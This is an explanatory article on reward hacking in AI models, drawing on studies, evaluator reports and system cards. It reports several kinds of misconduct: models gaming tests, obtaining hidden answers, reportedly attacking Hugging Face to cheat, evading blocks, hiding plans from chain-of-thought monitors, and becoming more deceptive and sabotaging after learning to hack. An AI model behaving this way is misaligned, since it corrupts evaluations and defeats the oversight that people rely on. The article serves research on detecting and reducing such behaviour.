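|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| Middling | 30% | 80% | 56% | 5.6% |
| Strong | 90% | 100% | 10% | 1% |

Beigi and colleagues' smallest model resembles the weak agent, which cannot exploit the flaw. Their larger models could find the loopholes but solved only about half the problems at best, so hacking earned more reward, and training made them more likely to hack. The stronger models in SpecBench were better at the real task, and the experiment did not train them by rewarding exploits across many problems.

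Skill stops being an advantage on harder tasks. If the strong agent in the table can solve only 20% of a new set of tasks but still finds every exploit, its hacking rate rises from 10% to 80% when it is always willing to hack. But hacks can also be harder to carry out on harder tasks, which is how *Countdown-Code* (2026) explained the lower hacking rates it found on a more difficult set of programming problems.

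The formula leaves out agents that hack even though they could have solved the task, as the 14-billion-parameter model seems to have done. It also treats willingness to hack as independent of ability, which is doubtful when training rewards successful exploits. But it explains why size alone predicts hacking poorly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports mixed results. In two studies, more capable models generally hacked more, though OpenAI's models were the exception in one and Anthropic's in the other. In SpecBench, more capable models generally hacked less.

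### Cheating in frontier models

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were hacking its tasks. According to a table that Rogero reproduces, the hacking rate in one set of runs was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with an added request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Differences of ten points may be due to chance, but the models evidently did not need to misunderstand the task to exploit it.

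A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements unreliable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

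| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | |

Counting a hack as a failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved the task honestly if the exploit had been unavailable. Counting it as a success treats skill at defeating the test as skill at the task. Discarding attempts that used hacks left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

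Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and data, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

Developers publish some hacking rates in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic tests models on coding problems that have no legitimate solution, so that skill at the real task cannot lower the rate. Notes on its card for Claude Mythos Preview, published as *Reward Hacking*, give these results:

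| Model | Hacking rate without a warning | With an instruction not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Mythos Preview was the more capable model, so its lower rate suggests that it was less willing to hack, particularly when told not to. For Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's card, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of hacking, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded and 6% showed active exploitation. These rates come from training in risky environments, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates on impossible problems.

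According to *The Double-Edged Sword of Code RL* (2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 also warned of cheating, including invented research results on some complex tasks. After publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Independent comparisons show large differences between developers. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports hacking rates in 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan. The rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On CheatBench, which uses other tasks and comes from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, according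 to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These rates depend heavily on the tasks, but the differences suggest that how a developer trains a model matters at least as much as the model's capability. The comparisons don't show which changes in training lowered the best rates.

### Changes to the reward and the environment

The most direct remedy is a better test. Beigi and colleagues switched their main model's training reward from the flawed tests to the complete ones at step 180, when about 40% of its answers were hacks. Within 20 steps the hacking rate fell to 6%, and it later reached 3%, while the share of honest solutions recovered towards 49%.

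The model could still hack. Its combined score on the three questions stayed at about 0.73. When the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, the hacking rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original training. A developer who repairs one training environment may therefore see the behaviour return quickly in another with a similar flaw.

Partial repairs worked less well. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, the model turned to the third, and 60 steps later between 49% and 61% of its answers exploited it. Developers have seen similar behaviour outside controlled experiments. Rogero recounts that the Qwen team at Alibaba blocked some of the actions its agents could use to find existing solutions online, and the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

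Adding more varied tests can help if the agent has the skill to pass them honestly. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. The average gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but rose by 25 points on the compiler task, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that placed conflicting demands on its code. The gap barely changed on several other tasks. A developer can also base the reward on hidden tests. This stops the agent from copying their answers, but it can still learn from its scores what the hidden tests tend to miss.

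Developers can penalise hacking as well as close loopholes. Rogero reports that the Qwen team reduced hacking, but did not eliminate it, by penalising particular patterns of activity during training. A reasoning model may also write that it plans to fool a test in its chain of thought, the text it produces before acting. If developers penalise the model for writing this, training can teach it to stop writing down its plans while it continues to hack. For this reason, OpenAI does not train against the chain of thought, and METR credits this policy with reducing pressure on models to hide their intentions. The grader that sets the reward should therefore assess the actions and the finished work, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning to help people find flaws in the environment.

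Even a separate monitor misses some of a model's knowledge. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the direct questions revealed, in nearly a third of cases, an understanding of exploits that did not appear in the written reasoning.

Asking the agent not to cheat is easier but has had uneven results. The warning roughly halved Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible problems, yet similar requests made little difference in METR's 2025 runs. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found no reliable benefit from telling agents to avoid strategies that would not generalise. Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own work for signs of hacking. When the task was to speed up code, reviewing after each visible improvement lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on a set of algorithm problems it raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

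### What a model learns from successful hacks

Hacking in training can also affect behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of a model that learned about reward hacks from specially written documents, then trained in coding environments the company had used for its own models. As the model learned to hack, its behaviour worsened on all six of the study's misalignment tests. Rogero lists deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research among the effects. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

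Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The same exploit then counts as following instructions, so rewarding it is less likely to teach the model to defy its developers. The method keeps the flawed reward but aims to limit what the model learns from it. Researchers don't fully understand why it works, and the study recommends it only alongside other safeguards. Later work has found gaps in its protection.

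Beigi and colleagues found that saved versions of their models that better understood how to exploit the coding tests also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. The understanding appeared about 45 training steps before the misaligned answers became common. This correlation does not show that understanding the exploit caused the misaligned answers.

A developer who trains a model to stop hacking therefore has to check whether it has learned to do the task honestly or to avoid detection. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, and that finding out whether such a model was honest or avoiding detection would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
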